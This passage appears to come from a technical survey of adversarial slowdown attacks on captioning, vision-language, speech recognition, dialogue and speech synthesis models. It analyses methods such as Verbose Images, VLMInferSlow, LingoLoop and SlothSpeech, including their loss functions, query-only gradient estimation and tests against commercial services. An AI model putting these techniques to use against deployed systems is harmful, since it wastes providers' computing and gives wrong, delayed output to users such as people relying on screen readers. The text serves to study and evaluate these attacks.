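Chen and colleagues call their perturbations unnoticeable, which is plausible. If the average L2 change were spread evenly over a 256-by-256 colour image, each value would move by about 0.01, or less than 3 of the 256 brightness levels. They based their judgement on the size of the changes and their own inspection of the images, and report no test with other viewers.

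The captions' BLEU scores fell from 0.10–0.20 on ordinary images to 0.00–0.03 on attacked ones. Anyone who read such a caption, or heard it through a screen reader, would notice that something was wrong, but software that checks only the size of the request or the look of the image would not detect the problem.

Part of the fall in BLEU comes from the added length alone, because BLEU measures the share of a caption's words and short phrases that also appear in the reference captions. If a model writes a perfect 10-word caption and then adds 50 unrelated words, the share of matching single words falls from 10/10 to 10/60, and the share of matching four-word phrases falls from 7/7 to 7/57. Combining the shares for phrases of one to four words, BLEU falls by 86%, from 1.00 to 0.14.

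The L2 attacks lowered BLEU by 91% to 100%, so they probably damaged the opening words too. That would fit L_dep, which pushes the model away from the words it would normally produce. Gao and colleagues found stronger evidence of damage to the opening words when they ran NICGSlowDown on BLIP-2, a larger model. The captions averaged 104 tokens, and only about 1% of their words matched the references. That share would usually have been higher if the output had begun with an intact ordinary caption.

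The rerun in *NICGSlowDown [CVPR22]* supports the BLEU results. It covered only the two Flickr8k models, whose scores on ordinary images were lower than in the paper, but BLEU again fell by 69% to 100%.

Captions that grew longer usually lost more of their BLEU score, but the loss doesn't depend on length alone. *VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack that lengthened captions by 52% to 128% on four newer models and lowered BLEU by only 21% to 38%. In NICGSlowDown's weakest result, decoder calls rose by 115% and BLEU fell by 69%. An attacker may therefore be able to slow a captioner down while leaving more of the description intact.

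Chen and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a visually impaired person who relies on captions while crossing a road and needs them immediately. NICGSlowDown would make the description wrong as well as late, and a wrong description could be dangerous even if it arrived on time.

### Attacking a captioner from outside

Chen and colleagues tested NICGSlowDown only with white-box access, which they consider reasonable for developers testing their own systems. They didn't test whether an image altered to slow one model also slows another.

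Wang and colleagues later found that the attack transferred poorly between newer models. In their tests of four such models on MS-COCO, images that NICGSlowDown had made for other models changed caption length by between −9% and +4%. When the attack had access to each model's own parameters, it lengthened captions by 43% to 54%. An outsider who can't copy or closely imitate a captioning model would therefore gain little from NICGSlowDown.

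The original four models are also small and fairly weak captioners by current standards. On ordinary images, the two trained on MS-COCO had BLEU scores of 0.10 and 0.11, while Wang and colleagues measured 0.24 for BLIP and 0.30 for GIT, both newer models. The two teams may have computed BLEU differently. Weak captioners may be easier to disrupt, so the increases of 400% or more don't show how much a better model's captions would lengthen under the same 60-token cap.

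## Verbose Images and VLMInferSlow: long captions from large vision-language models

Large vision-language models now do most image captioning. They use an image encoder to convert the image into input for a language model, which processes it along with a text prompt. Normal output length depends heavily on the prompt. In an example from Gao and colleagues, MiniGPT-4 used 10 tokens to describe a photograph in one sentence and 223 to describe it in detail.

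NICGSlowDown also lengthens these models' captions, but it lowers the scores of the tokens in the current caption. Many newer models choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the caption changes from run to run. Gao and colleagues designed Verbose Images, another white-box attack, to avoid depending on a single caption.

### Three losses

Verbose Images lowers a weighted sum of three losses. The first is the average probability of the end-of-sequence token (EOS) over the N tokens of the caption:

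L₁ = (1/N) × Σ pᵢ(EOS)

The second makes the model less certain at every step:

L₂ = Σ D(pᵢ ‖ U)

U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far pᵢ is from U. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give D = 1.22, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give D = 0.11. This loss doesn't depend on which token the model chose.

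The third loss concerns the hidden states gᵢ, the vectors that the model computes for each generated token:

L₃ = −‖[g₁; g₂; … ; g_N]‖∗

The double bars with a star stand for the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. It is larger when the vectors point in different directions. Two vectors of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. Gao and colleagues use it to make the tokens more diverse, although the norm also grows when the vectors get longer.

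The attack takes 1,000 gradient steps. After each step, it caps the change to each pixel value at 8 of the 256 brightness levels (ε = 8).

### Weights that change over time

The three losses differ greatly in size, so the attack rescales them to match L₂ and then divides each by a function of the step number t. For the EOS loss, the weight is

λ₁(t) = |L₂| / |L₁| / T₁(t), where T₁(t) = a₁ × ln(t) + b₁

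The other two weights follow the same pattern. To smooth out sudden changes, each new weight is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the freshly computed one. With the printed settings for a and b, and before smoothing, the losses have these sizes relative to L₂:

| Step t | EOS loss, 1/T₁ | Diversity loss, 1/T₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

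For the uncertainty loss, a₂ and b₂ are both 0, so the printed formula divides by zero. The code presumably gives that loss a fixed weight. The EOS weight is negative for the first seven steps, which would make EOS more likely. This probably has little effect, since the attack runs for 1,000 steps.

The schedule does seem to help. On BLIP-2, captions averaged 152 tokens without the changing weights or the smoothing, and 227 with both.

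### Results on four models

Gao and colleagues tested 1,000 images from MS-COCO and 1,000 from ImageNet, another large image collection, with a length cap of 512 tokens. These are the average caption lengths on MS-COCO:

| Model | Ordinary image | Sponge | NICGSlowDown | Verbose Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 | 66 | 179 | 319 |
| BLIP-2 | 9 | 23 | 104 | 227 |
| InstructBLIP | 64 | 93 | 94 | 140 |
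| MiniGPT-4 | 45 | 220 | 233 | 321 |

The abstract reports that captions became 7.87 times as long on MS-COCO. This figure is the average caption length under attack across all four models, divided by the average ordinary length. For individual models, the factor ranges from 2.2 on InstructBLIP to 32 on BLIP. Latency rose by similar factors, from 0.21 to 5.13 seconds on BLIP and from 10.4 to 67.1 seconds on MiniGPT-4.

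The averages also don't show that the captions were split between very long and short ones. Some attacked images had little effect, and others made InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 output a short apology for being unable to describe the image.

The longer captions were mostly wrong. On BLIP, the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture rose from 11% to 80%.

### What the ablation and the decoding tests add

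On BLIP-2, each loss lengthened captions by itself:

| Losses used | Average tokens |
|---|---|
| EOS only | 119 |
| Uncertainty only | 140 |
| Diversity only | 104 |
| Uncertainty and diversity | 177 |
| All three | 227 |

The attack therefore made captions about 20 times as long by disturbing the choice of words, without directly targeting EOS. This result supports the idea behind the second loss in NICGSlowDown.

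The decoding method also made a large difference. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens (here k = 10), and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%. The main results use nucleus sampling.

| Decoding on BLIP-2 | Ordinary | Sponge | NICGSlowDown | Verbose Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 8 | 8 | 195 | 324 |
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 10 | 10 | 306 | 437 |
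| Top-k sampling | 8 | 9 | 208 | 293 |
| Nucleus sampling | 9 | 23 | 104 | 227 |

Random sampling may shorten attacked captions because it can draw EOS even when EOS is unlikely. If EOS keeps a probability of 0.5% at every step, greedy decoding never selects it, but a sampler that can draw it has only about an 8% chance of going 512 steps without stopping. Sponge images had almost no effect on BLIP-2 except under nucleus sampling, so their score under nucleus sampling probably comes from a few captions that happened to run very long.

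Raising the token cap lengthened the attacked captions almost in proportion. BLIP-2's attacked captions averaged 62 tokens with a cap of 128 and 418 with a cap of 1,024, while its ordinary captions stayed at about 8. The same attack can therefore lengthen captions by a factor of 8 or 51, depending on the cap.

Making one attacked image for BLIP-2 took 442 seconds and about 67,000 joules. Each time the attacker submits the image, the victim's system uses about 300 extra joules, so the attacker has to submit it about 220 times before the victim's extra energy use exceeds the energy used to make the image.

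### Estimating a gradient from outputs

VLMInferSlow estimates the gradient instead of computing it, so it doesn't need the model's parameters. It uses zero-order optimisation, which shifts the input slightly in random directions and measures how a score changes.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the score is 10 + 3a − b, where a and b are the changes to the pixels. The attacker doesn't know this formula but can measure the score. Testing two directions, forwards and backwards, with a step of 0.1 gives:

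| Direction | Score forwards | Score backwards | Difference ÷ 0.2 | Multiplied by direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 10.2 | 9.8 | 2 | (2, 2) |
| (1, −1) | 10.4 | 9.6 | 4 | (4, −4) |

The last column averages (3, −1), which is exactly the gradient, so the attacker knows to brighten the first pixel and darken the second.

The estimate is much less accurate for a real image, which has far more values. Wang and colleagues use only five random directions per step for an image with 150,528 values, so most of the gradient goes unmeasured. Small improvements still add up over many steps. Each step queries the model with ten test images, so the 500-step attack takes 5,000 queries per image.

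The test images are also much noisier than the final one. If their noise uses the same 0-to-1 scale as the pixels, it has an L2 norm of about 39. The changes in the final images averaged about 10 on one of the models, well below the limit of 64. A person comparing only the original and final images would not see the noisier test images that the provider receives during the search.

### A score that puts length first

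VLMInferSlow raises this score:

N − 0.5 × Σ 0.1^(N−i) × pᵢ(EOS) − 0.1 × V

N is the caption length. V is the average distance from a uniform distribution, as in Verbose Images, but computed only over the 100 most probable tokens.

The middle term multiplies the EOS probability at the last step by 1, at the step before it by 0.1, then by 0.01, and so on. In the earlier example "A dog runs in snow", EOS had a probability of 0.09 at the fifth step and 0.91 at the sixth. The weighted sum is 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.919, nearly all of it from the step where the caption ended. Equal weights did only slightly worse in the experiment.

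Length dominates the score. The other two terms add at most about 1.02 in total, so one extra token outweighs almost any change in the probabilities. Those terms mainly help to rank test images whose captions are the same length, by showing which image came closest to making the model continue. On a small Flamingo-style model, scoring by length alone raised output by 64%, scoring by the other two terms raised it by 35%, and using all three raised it by 128%.

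Wang and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but it requires a service that returns the probabilities of EOS and of the top 100 tokens at each step. An attacker who sees only the text could use only the length term.

### How earlier attacks did under the same conditions

The main experiment used greedy decoding on 1,000 images from each of MS-COCO and ImageNet. The table shows the percentage increase in caption length on MS-COCO. "Transferred" means the researchers made the images on other models.

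| Model | VLMInferSlow | Verbose Images, transferred | Verbose Images, white-box | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | 128% | −3% | 122% | −8% |
| BLIP | 72% | −7% | 125% | 29% |
| GIT | 76% | 8% | 100% | 21% |
| Florence-2 | 52% | −3% | 20% | 0% |

The largest increase reported in the abstract, 128.47%, is in caption length on Flamingo, whose language model has only 125 million parameters. Latency on that model rose by 106% and energy use by 115%. In a further test on larger models, captions grew by 79% on LLaVA-1.5, 61% on Qwen2.5-VL and 47% on MiniGPT-4.

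The comparison with white-box attacks favors VLMInferSlow, because Wang and colleagues ran those attacks for only 50 steps. Gao and colleagues ran Verbose Images for 1,000 steps and lengthened BLIP's captions by about 3,080%, compared with 125% in Wang and colleagues' test. They also used a different decoding method and perturbation limit, but a gap that large suggests that 50 steps were far too few for the attack to reach its full effect.

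A short search may also explain some of the poor transfer. Gao and colleagues found that images made for three other models lengthened MiniGPT-4's captions from 45 tokens to between 229 and 297. But some of their transfer results look wrong. They list BLIP as taking 10.23 seconds to write 48.5 tokens, although it wrote 319 tokens in half that time in the main test. The transfer figures for BLIP closely match MiniGPT-4's results on ordinary images, so they may have measured the wrong model.

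### LingoLoop: making the model repeat itself

Verbose Images pushes a model towards more varied text. *LingoLoop Attack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead pushes models into loops, and it is also white-box.

They first ran each model on 10,000 ordinary images and recorded how likely EOS was after each part of speech. For example, it was much more likely after punctuation than after an adjective. The attack lowers the probability of EOS at every step, but gives more weight to the steps where captions usually end. If EOS had an average probability of 2% after a full stop and 0.001% after an adjective, the step after the full stop would count 2,000 times as much as the step after the adjective.

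A second loss shrinks the hidden states to try to cause loops, because Fu and colleagues had noticed that looping outputs came with smaller and less varied hidden states. This is nearly the opposite of the diversity loss in Verbose Images, which rewards larger and more varied states.

The ablation used Qwen2.5-VL-3B with greedy decoding, 100 MS-COCO images and a cap of 1,024:

| Attack | Average tokens |
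|---|---|
| None | 68 |
| Verbose Images | 328 |
| Hidden-state loss only | 562 |
| EOS loss, equal weights | 844 |
| EOS loss, weighted by part of speech | 927 |
| Both losses | 964 |
| Both losses with momentum | 1,024 |

Momentum here carries part of each gradient step over into the next. The equal-weights result is the most surprising. This version lowers the average probability of EOS, as the first loss in Verbose Images does, yet it produced more than twice as many tokens as the full Verbose Images attack. Either the uncertainty and diversity losses weaken the attack on this model, or Fu and colleagues ran Verbose Images with unsuitable settings. Their part-of-speech weights and loops improve on a simple EOS loss by about a fifth, much less than their improvement over Verbose Images.

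In the main test, on 200 MS-COCO images, LingoLoop brought Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InstructBLIP close to the cap, with averages of 1,020 and 1,002 tokens. The attack was somewhat less effective on larger or newer models, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaging 798 tokens and InternVL3-8B 554. All four normally wrote between 67 and 89 tokens.

Fu and colleagues also took images made with a cap of 2,048 tokens and tested them unchanged with a cap of about 32,000. Qwen2.5-VL-3B then generated an average of 23,845 tokens on MS-COCO and 23,055 on ImageNet, 352 and 368 times the normal length. These averages are about three quarters of the cap, so most loops lasted a very long time but some ended before reaching it.

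### The same attack with very different scores

*An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents another white-box attack, or nearly so. It first trains a language model to write a prompt that makes the target produce long output. It then adjusts the image until the encoder's output resembles many repetitions of a short piece of that prompt. This second stage needs the parameters of the target's image encoder and connecting module, but not those of its language model.

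With output capped at 1,024 tokens, the attack produced more than 1,000 tokens on at least 99 of 100 MS-COCO images for each of four models. Gu and colleagues say it produced more than 10,000 tokens from a single query, but these experiments couldn't have done so under that cap. The figure may come from the paper's title.

Luo and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both reran Verbose Images on InstructBLIP, so three groups have now tested the same attack on the same model:

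| Test | Decoding | Attack steps | Ordinary tokens | Attacked tokens | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Nucleus | 1,000 | 64 | 140 | 512 |
| Fu and colleagues | Greedy | 300 | 86 | 332 | 1,024 |
| Luo and colleagues | Greedy | 5,000 | 12 | 1,004 | 1,024 |

The attack's captions filled 27% of the available length in the first test and 98% in the last. They were 2.2, 3.9 and 86 times the normal length across the three tests. The prompts also differed, which probably explains why ordinary captions were so much shorter in the last test. A new attack's lead over Verbose Images is therefore weak evidence that it is better, unless the researchers also tuned Verbose Images carefully.

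### Attacks that see only the finished answer

In *ChronoPatch*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the need for token probabilities by using only the length of the finished answer. Their attack places patches over at most 5% of the image. It finds them with a genetic search like the one for sponge examples, starting from 100 random arrangements. A second stage makes the patches fainter while checking that the answer stays long, but they may remain visible.

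With a cap of 1,024 tokens, answers grew from about 404 tokens to 938 on Qwen3-VL-8B and from about 244 to 1,022 on InternVL3-8B. On LLaVA-1.5 they grew by only 45%. Xing and colleagues report a 48% increase for BLIP, but the average lengths they give work out to an increase of about 32%.

They also tried a simpler method that chose patches at random and kept the best. With this method, Qwen3-VL-8B reached the cap for 63% of images, compared with 96% for the full first stage. Much of the attack's success therefore comes from trying many changes, as with the attacks on translators.

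The attack needed more queries on larger models. Within 500 queries, it reached the cap on 92% of images for the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and 36% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

Xing and colleagues then attacked three commercial services with at most 500 queries each:

| Model | Increase in answer length | Increase in latency |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 82% | 125% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42% | 82% |
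| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 129% |

Latency rose by a larger percentage than length on all three, which can't happen under the straight-line model of running time. The difference could come from changes in server load or from work that the reported token counts leave out, so the length figures are better evidence of the patches' effect than the latency figures.

LingoLoop's results on commercial models are harder to interpret because they use Verbose Images, not ordinary pictures, as the baseline. Images made on Qwen2.5-VL-7B led GPT-4o to write 23% more words than Verbose Images did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 31% more.

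### When a long answer may be normal

The ChronoPatch results concern open-ended description more than captioning. Qwen3-VL-8B normally writes 404 tokens about a picture and could reasonably write 600 about a more complicated one. Its answers also have less room to grow than a captioning model's. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, they could lengthen by at most about 154%, and the attack lengthened them by 133%.

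Repetition helps distinguish a detailed answer from a faulty one. Under attack, the share of four-token sequences that repeated earlier ones rose from 0.4% to 30% on Qwen3-VL-8B and from 8% to 66% on InternVL3-8B, so those answers had clearly gone wrong. On LLaVA-1.5 the share rose only from 0.4% to 3%, so its longer answers may have looked fairly normal.

The results for BLIP, BLIP-2, GIT and the small Flamingo model concern captioning in the narrow sense, because these models normally write a sentence or less without any instructions. LingoLoop's main test is a looser form of captioning, in which Fu and colleagues asked the Qwen models "What is shown in this image?" A short paragraph of far fewer than 1,000 tokens would normally answer that question.

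The effect is clearest with short factual questions. BLIP-2 normally answered questions about pictures in 6 tokens, and Verbose Images raised that to 272. Fu and colleagues paired LingoLoop images with unrelated questions. When asked which planet is closest to the Sun, Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 10 tokens with ordinary images and 129 with attacked ones. In one published answer, it correctly named Mercury, then added more claims, a few of them false, and a long string of repeated hashtags.

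At the other extreme, the attacker can change the prompt as well as the image. In *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization*, Ni, Peng and colleagues (2026) combined small image changes with prompts built around visual details, positions and the meaning of the scene. Latency rose to more than 4.6 times normal on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 36.6 times on BLIP-2, and the outputs contained almost no loops. Ni and colleagues call their method the first of its kind, but Gao and colleagues had already optimised an image together with eight prompt tokens, which raised BLIP-2's output from 6 tokens to 270.

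Ni and colleagues' controls indicate that neither the longer prompt nor the image change explains the whole increase. But a longer reply is reasonable when the prompt draws attention to more details, so the slowdown is weaker evidence of a fault than a 1,000-token reply to a fixed request for a caption.

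## The same test on speech recognition, dialogue and speech synthesis

Small input changes can also make speech recognisers, chatbots and speech synthesisers produce too much output. A long output is easier to identify as a fault in speech recognition and synthesis than in dialogue, because the length of a recording limits how long its transcript can plausibly be and the length of a text limits how long it should take to read aloud, while a chat reply has no comparable limit.

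### SlothSpeech: noise that lengthens a transcript

Haque, Shah and colleagues (2023) introduced the first slowdown attack on speech recognition in *SlothSpeech*. They found that popular recognisers on Hugging Face mainly use two kinds of decoder. CTC models produce a fixed number of tokens and then remove the unneeded ones, so an attacker cannot delay the point at which they stop. Others, including OpenAI's Whisper, generate text until they select the end-of-sequence token (EOS), as translation models do.

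SlothSpeech attacks the second kind by adding faint noise to a recording. It needs white-box access, takes 100 gradient steps and keeps the version with the longest transcript. The printed loss is

L = (1/n) × Σ lᵢ(EOS) + qₙ

where lᵢ(EOS) is the likelihood of EOS at step i and qₙ is the probability of the second most likely token at the last step. Haque and colleagues want to lower the first term and raise the second, so that the runner-up replaces EOS. But because the formula adds the two terms, lowering the loss pushes both down. The printed algorithm then adds the gradient, which pushes both up. The code probably has the right signs, since the attack brought nearly every transcript from one model to the length cap.

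These are the average transcript lengths, in tokens, on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks:

| Recogniser | Normal | Random noise | Attack, L2 | Attack, L-infinity | Rise in latency, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech2Text | 22 | 22 | 1,001 | 1,001 | 3,900% |
| Speech2Text2 | 24 | 29 | 153 | 430 | 1,791% |
| Whisper | 23 | 23 | 43 | 43 | 69% |

Haque and colleagues capped outputs at 1,001 tokens, but lowered the cap to 500 for Speech2Text2 on the other two datasets, OpenSLR and VCTK, because longer outputs overloaded the GPU. The cap probably never affected Whisper, whose decoder has only 448 positions for text. One of the Speech2Text2 figures looks wrong, because the two versions of the attack took almost the same time (10.7 seconds) despite the large difference in output length.

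Even without an attack, Speech2Text sometimes kept generating until it reached the length cap. On OpenSLR, this happened with at least one unaltered recording, and the average transcript had 91 tokens, compared with 22 to 24 for the other two models. If its other transcripts averaged 22 tokens, about 7% of the recordings must have produced transcripts that reached the cap. On VCTK, the longest transcript of an unaltered recording had 199 tokens, but adding random noise caused at least one transcript to reach the cap.

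### A stronger attack on Whisper

Whisper looked fairly resistant in these tests, but *MORE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lengthened its transcripts much further. The attack first makes the transcript wrong. It then takes the current output, removes EOS, writes the text twice in a row and adjusts the noise so that Whisper produces the doubled version. At regular intervals it doubles the latest output again.

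On 500 LibriSpeech recordings, the attack raised the average transcript length from 22 tokens to between 214 and 301 across five sizes of Whisper. The speech had about 56 times the amplitude of the added noise (a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels). Under attack, the largest model made fewer transcription errors than the smallest, but its transcripts were just as long.

Gao, Li and colleagues also reran SlothSpeech and got 80 to 156 tokens, compared with 43 in the original test. Their SlothSpeech scores match those of MORE's own EOS term to two decimal places, so they may have used that term, which has the correct signs, instead of the original code. The model size or noise level could also explain the difference in token counts.

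An ablation on the smallest Whisper model, using recordings from the LJ Speech dataset, separates the parts of the attack:

| Version | Average tokens | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 19 | 5% |
| EOS term only | 116 | 47% |
| Doubling only | 270 | 7% |
| Full attack | 297 | 91% |

The error rate covers only the start of each transcript, up to the length of the correct text. So with doubling alone, Whisper transcribed the speech almost as well as usual and then added about 250 unneeded tokens. Gao, Li and colleagues count this as a failure to damage accuracy, but an attacker who only wants to waste computing time might prefer this result.

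Whisper pads every recording shorter than 30 seconds to that length, so encoding takes the same time for all of them. On the largest model, running time rose almost linearly with output length. *MORE* estimates that computation grew 10- to 14-fold, but this is the ratio of token counts and doesn't account separately for encoding, so the true factor is probably lower.

The length of a recording gives a rough test of whether a transcript is too long. A fast speaker saying four words per second would produce about 180 tokens in 30 seconds, at 1.5 tokens per word. MORE's transcripts averaged more than that on every model, even though most LibriSpeech recordings are much shorter than 30 seconds. The 43-token transcripts from the original Whisper test are harder to judge this way, because a fast speaker could fit that many tokens into an ordinary recording. A transcript can also be too short, as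 in *Muting Whisper* (2024), where a 0.64-second sound placed before the speech makes Whisper output nothing.

### Dialogue: longer replies to an edited message

A chatbot bases its reply on the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. In *White-Box Multi-Objective Adversarial Attack on Dialogue Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) left the chat history unchanged and altered at most five words of the latest message. Their attack, DGSlow, is designed to make the reply long and irrelevant.

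Its length loss is nearly the same as NICGSlowDown's. A second loss lowers the probability of a reference reply from the dataset. The combined gradient shows which words to replace, and BERT suggests 50 substitutes for each. DGSlow discards antonyms, edits that fail a grammar check and messages whose meaning has drifted too far from the original. It then scores each remaining message as

reply length / Σ p(reference token)

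Suppose one edit produces a 30-token reply and reference probabilities that sum to 3, while another produces a 20-token reply and a sum of 1. Their scores are 10 and 20, so the search ranks the second edit higher even though its reply is shorter.

Li and colleagues tested small versions of DialoGPT, BART and T5 on 100 conversations from each of four datasets. The table shows average reply lengths in tokens for one of these datasets, EmpatheticDialogues. The third column covers four attacks designed only to reduce accuracy.

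| Model | Normal | Accuracy attacks | NMTSloth | DGSlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 14 | 15–18 | 24 | 25 |
| BART | 15 | 20–22 | 30 | 34 |
| T5 | 15 | 17 | 36 | 39 |

DGSlow lengthened replies by 57% to 155% across all four datasets. These percentages are approximate because the normal lengths may come from a different set of conversations. The paper doesn't report a length cap or latency.

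NMTSloth, the translation attack, lengthened T5's dialogue replies by 61% to 136%. When T5 was used for translation, editing a single token had increased decoder calls by 307%. The smaller effect in dialogue could be due to the fixed dialogue history, a lower cap on output length, or training on short replies, but no experiment has tested which of these is responsible.

A DGSlow attack counts as successful if the message keeps its meaning and the reply matches the reference even slightly less well, whether or not the reply is longer. DGSlow's success rates of 48% to 98% are therefore not evidence of a slowdown.

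Messages edited to attack one model also lengthened other models' replies, by 31% to 75% on EmpatheticDialogues. Part of this increase probably has nothing to do with EOS, since the accuracy attacks also lengthened BART's replies, by 34% to 52%. On T5, though, messages edited for other models produced 24-token replies, compared with 17 tokens for the accuracy attacks.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out that dialogue has no single right answer, which means there is no single right length either. In one published example, a user describes how to cook salmon, and DialoGPT normally replies that it isn't a big fan of fish, although it said earlier in the chat that it loved fish. After two small word changes, it answers "That sounds wonderful - what do you like for side dishes?" and describes some vegetables. This reply is longer but arguably better.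 Another attacked reply in the same conversation contains the phrase "My parents are over meaning feet", which is plainly a fault. Length alone doesn't show whether a reply is faulty, so, as with sentence completion, a modest increase is weak evidence that anything went wrong.

### TTSlow: speech that runs on after the text

A speech synthesiser reads text aloud, so its output length is measured in time. *TTSlow* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), led from Singapore's public research agency A*STAR, tested attacks on two synthesisers. One version of the attack replaces 5% of the characters in the text, either with different characters or with homoglyphs, which look the same but have different codes. The other changes the speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice, so someone who can only type text into a service couldn't use it.

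The two synthesisers determine length differently, so each needs its own loss:

- SpeechT5 generates sound step by step and predicts at each step whether to stop. The attack pushes this prediction towards "don't stop".
- VITS has no stopping decision. It predicts how long each unit of text should last and then generates the speech in parallel. The attack increases the sum of the predicted durations.

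Gao, Chen and colleagues tested 100 sentences from each of three datasets. These are the average increases in audio length:

| Model | Change | LJ Speech | LibriSpeech | English dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechT5 | Random characters | 31% | 32% | 15% |
| SpeechT5 | Text attack | 79% | 62% | 53% |
| SpeechT5 | Voice attack, L2 | 300% | 313% | 223% |
| VITS | Text attack | 47% | 50% | 31% |
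| VITS | Voice attack, L-infinity | 185% | 146% | 125% |

The reported speech lengths are labelled "frames", but the numbers only make sense as audio samples. Hugging Face's *SpeechT5* documentation lists a rate of 16,000 samples per second. At that rate, the voice attack lengthened the average LJ Speech sentence from 6.6 to 26.5 seconds.

The normal lengths are identical for both synthesisers, so they are probably the durations of the original human recordings. If so, the increases reflect both the attack and any difference between the model's usual pace and the human reader's. That difference would also affect the reported average success rate of 90%, which treats any output at least 20% longer than the original as a success. Random character changes alone met that standard for 80% of LJ Speech sentences on SpeechT5.

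### A cap that depends on the text

*TTSlow* doesn't report a length cap, but its results suggest there was one. In the Hugging Face discussion *speecht5_tts model config contains unused and non-default parameter "max_length"*, JackismyShephard noted that SpeechT5 ignores the usual length cap when it generates speech and uses a setting called `maxlenratio` instead. This setting is the maximum ratio of output length to input text length, according to OpenVINO, a toolkit for running models.

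The longest outputs of the voice attack on SpeechT5 almost certainly ran until they reached the length cap. They had 742,400, 773,120, 860,160 and 1,817,600 samples, all multiples of 5,120. SpeechT5 produces 256 samples for each frame of its spectrogram (a representation of sound frequencies over time), so 5,120 samples are 20 frames, and Hugging Face's default cap is 20 frames per input token.

At that ratio, SpeechT5 can generate at most 0.32 seconds of audio per character. A sentence of 140 characters takes roughly 10 seconds to read aloud and could produce at most 45 seconds of audio. Whatever the length of the text, an attack can make the speech at most about four or five times as long. The average on LJ Speech, four times as long, is close to that limit.

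A synthesiser is clearly malfunctioning if it takes 36 seconds to read a sentence that should take 10. In one 36-second example, Google's Gemini model transcribed the end of the speech as "chauffeur" several times in a row, where the text had the name Schoeffer. Even without an attack, step-by-step synthesisers can repeat or skip words when they misalign the speech with the text, a problem that *FastSpeech* (2019) was designed to fix.

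Longer audio doesn't always take proportionally longer to generate. *Glow-TTS* (2020) reports that a parallel synthesiser took about 40 milliseconds to generate the spectrogram regardless of length, while the time for Tacotron 2, a step-by-step model, rose linearly with length. For a minute of speech, turning the spectrogram into sound took 96% of the parallel system's total time. Gao, Chen and colleagues published time and energy charts only for SpeechT5 on LJ Speech, and gave no average increases. The VITS results therefore show that the speech became longer, but not how much slower the model became.

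### The three tasks side by side

For each experiment, the table gives the range of average output lengths across models and datasets. The units, caps and baselines differ too much between experiments to rank the increases.

| Task and attack | Input changed | Perturbation unit | Normal length | Cap | Increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, SlothSpeech | Recording | L2 or L-infinity distance | 18–91 tokens | 1,001 tokens, or 500 in two tests | 70% to 4,415% |
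| Speech recognition, MORE | Recording | L-infinity distance | 19–22 tokens | Not reported | 826% to 1,661% |
| Dialogue, DGSlow | Latest message | Up to 5 words | 11–16 tokens | Not reported | 57% to 155% |
| Speech synthesis, TTSlow (text) | Text | 5% of characters | 6.4–6.7 seconds | Not reported | 31% to 79% |
| Speech synthesis, TTSlow (voice) | Speaker embedding | L2 or L-infinity distance | 6.4–6.7 seconds | Not reported | 41% to 313% |

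## What the attacks show about output-length control

Slowdown attacks work because most of these models never set the output length directly. The length depends on a series of separate estimates of how likely the end-of-sequence token (EOS) is, and changing one estimate can alter all the later ones.

### How a small change removes the stop

During training, the model learns to predict each token of a human translation from the tokens before it. For a source sentence x and a translation y of n tokens, the last of which is EOS, the loss is

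−Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x), summed over i = 1 to n

The end-of-sequence (EOS) token contributes one of the n terms in the training loss. Halving its probability from 0.90 to 0.45 raises the loss by 0.69, the same as halving any other token's probability. The loss has no term for total length. During training, the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of the human translation, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes and is never penalised for running on to 500 tokens.

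Suppose that after "I like reading" the model gives EOS a probability of 0.46 and "books" 0.44. If a typo in the source shifts two percentage points from EOS to "books", then "books" becomes the more likely token and greedy decoding continues. This usually does little harm, because "I like reading books" is also a complete sentence and EOS will probably be the most likely token at the next step. In a runaway, some other token must be more likely than EOS at every later step too. That is more likely to happen once the output no longer resembles the training translations, because the model learned when to stop only from those.

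What a model learns about stopping may not carry over to unfamiliar lengths. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trained some models to predict EOS and others without it, then forced both kinds to produce outputs of the correct length. On a bracket-closing task, the models without EOS did well on sequences ten times as long as those in training. The models with EOS did worse, partly because their hidden states depended unnecessarily on position in the sequence. Because the experiment fixed the output length, it doesn't show how often such models would fail to stop on their own.

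### Second place under greedy decoding and sampling

Under greedy decoding, EOS can stay in second place indefinitely, however probable it is. Plain sampling can draw any token, so if EOS has the same probability p at every step, the output takes 1/p further tokens on average, counting EOS itself:

| Probability of EOS | Most probable other token | Greedy decoding | Plain sampling, average |
|---|---|---|---|
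| 0.49 | 0.51 | Never stops | 2 tokens |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | Never stops | 10 tokens |
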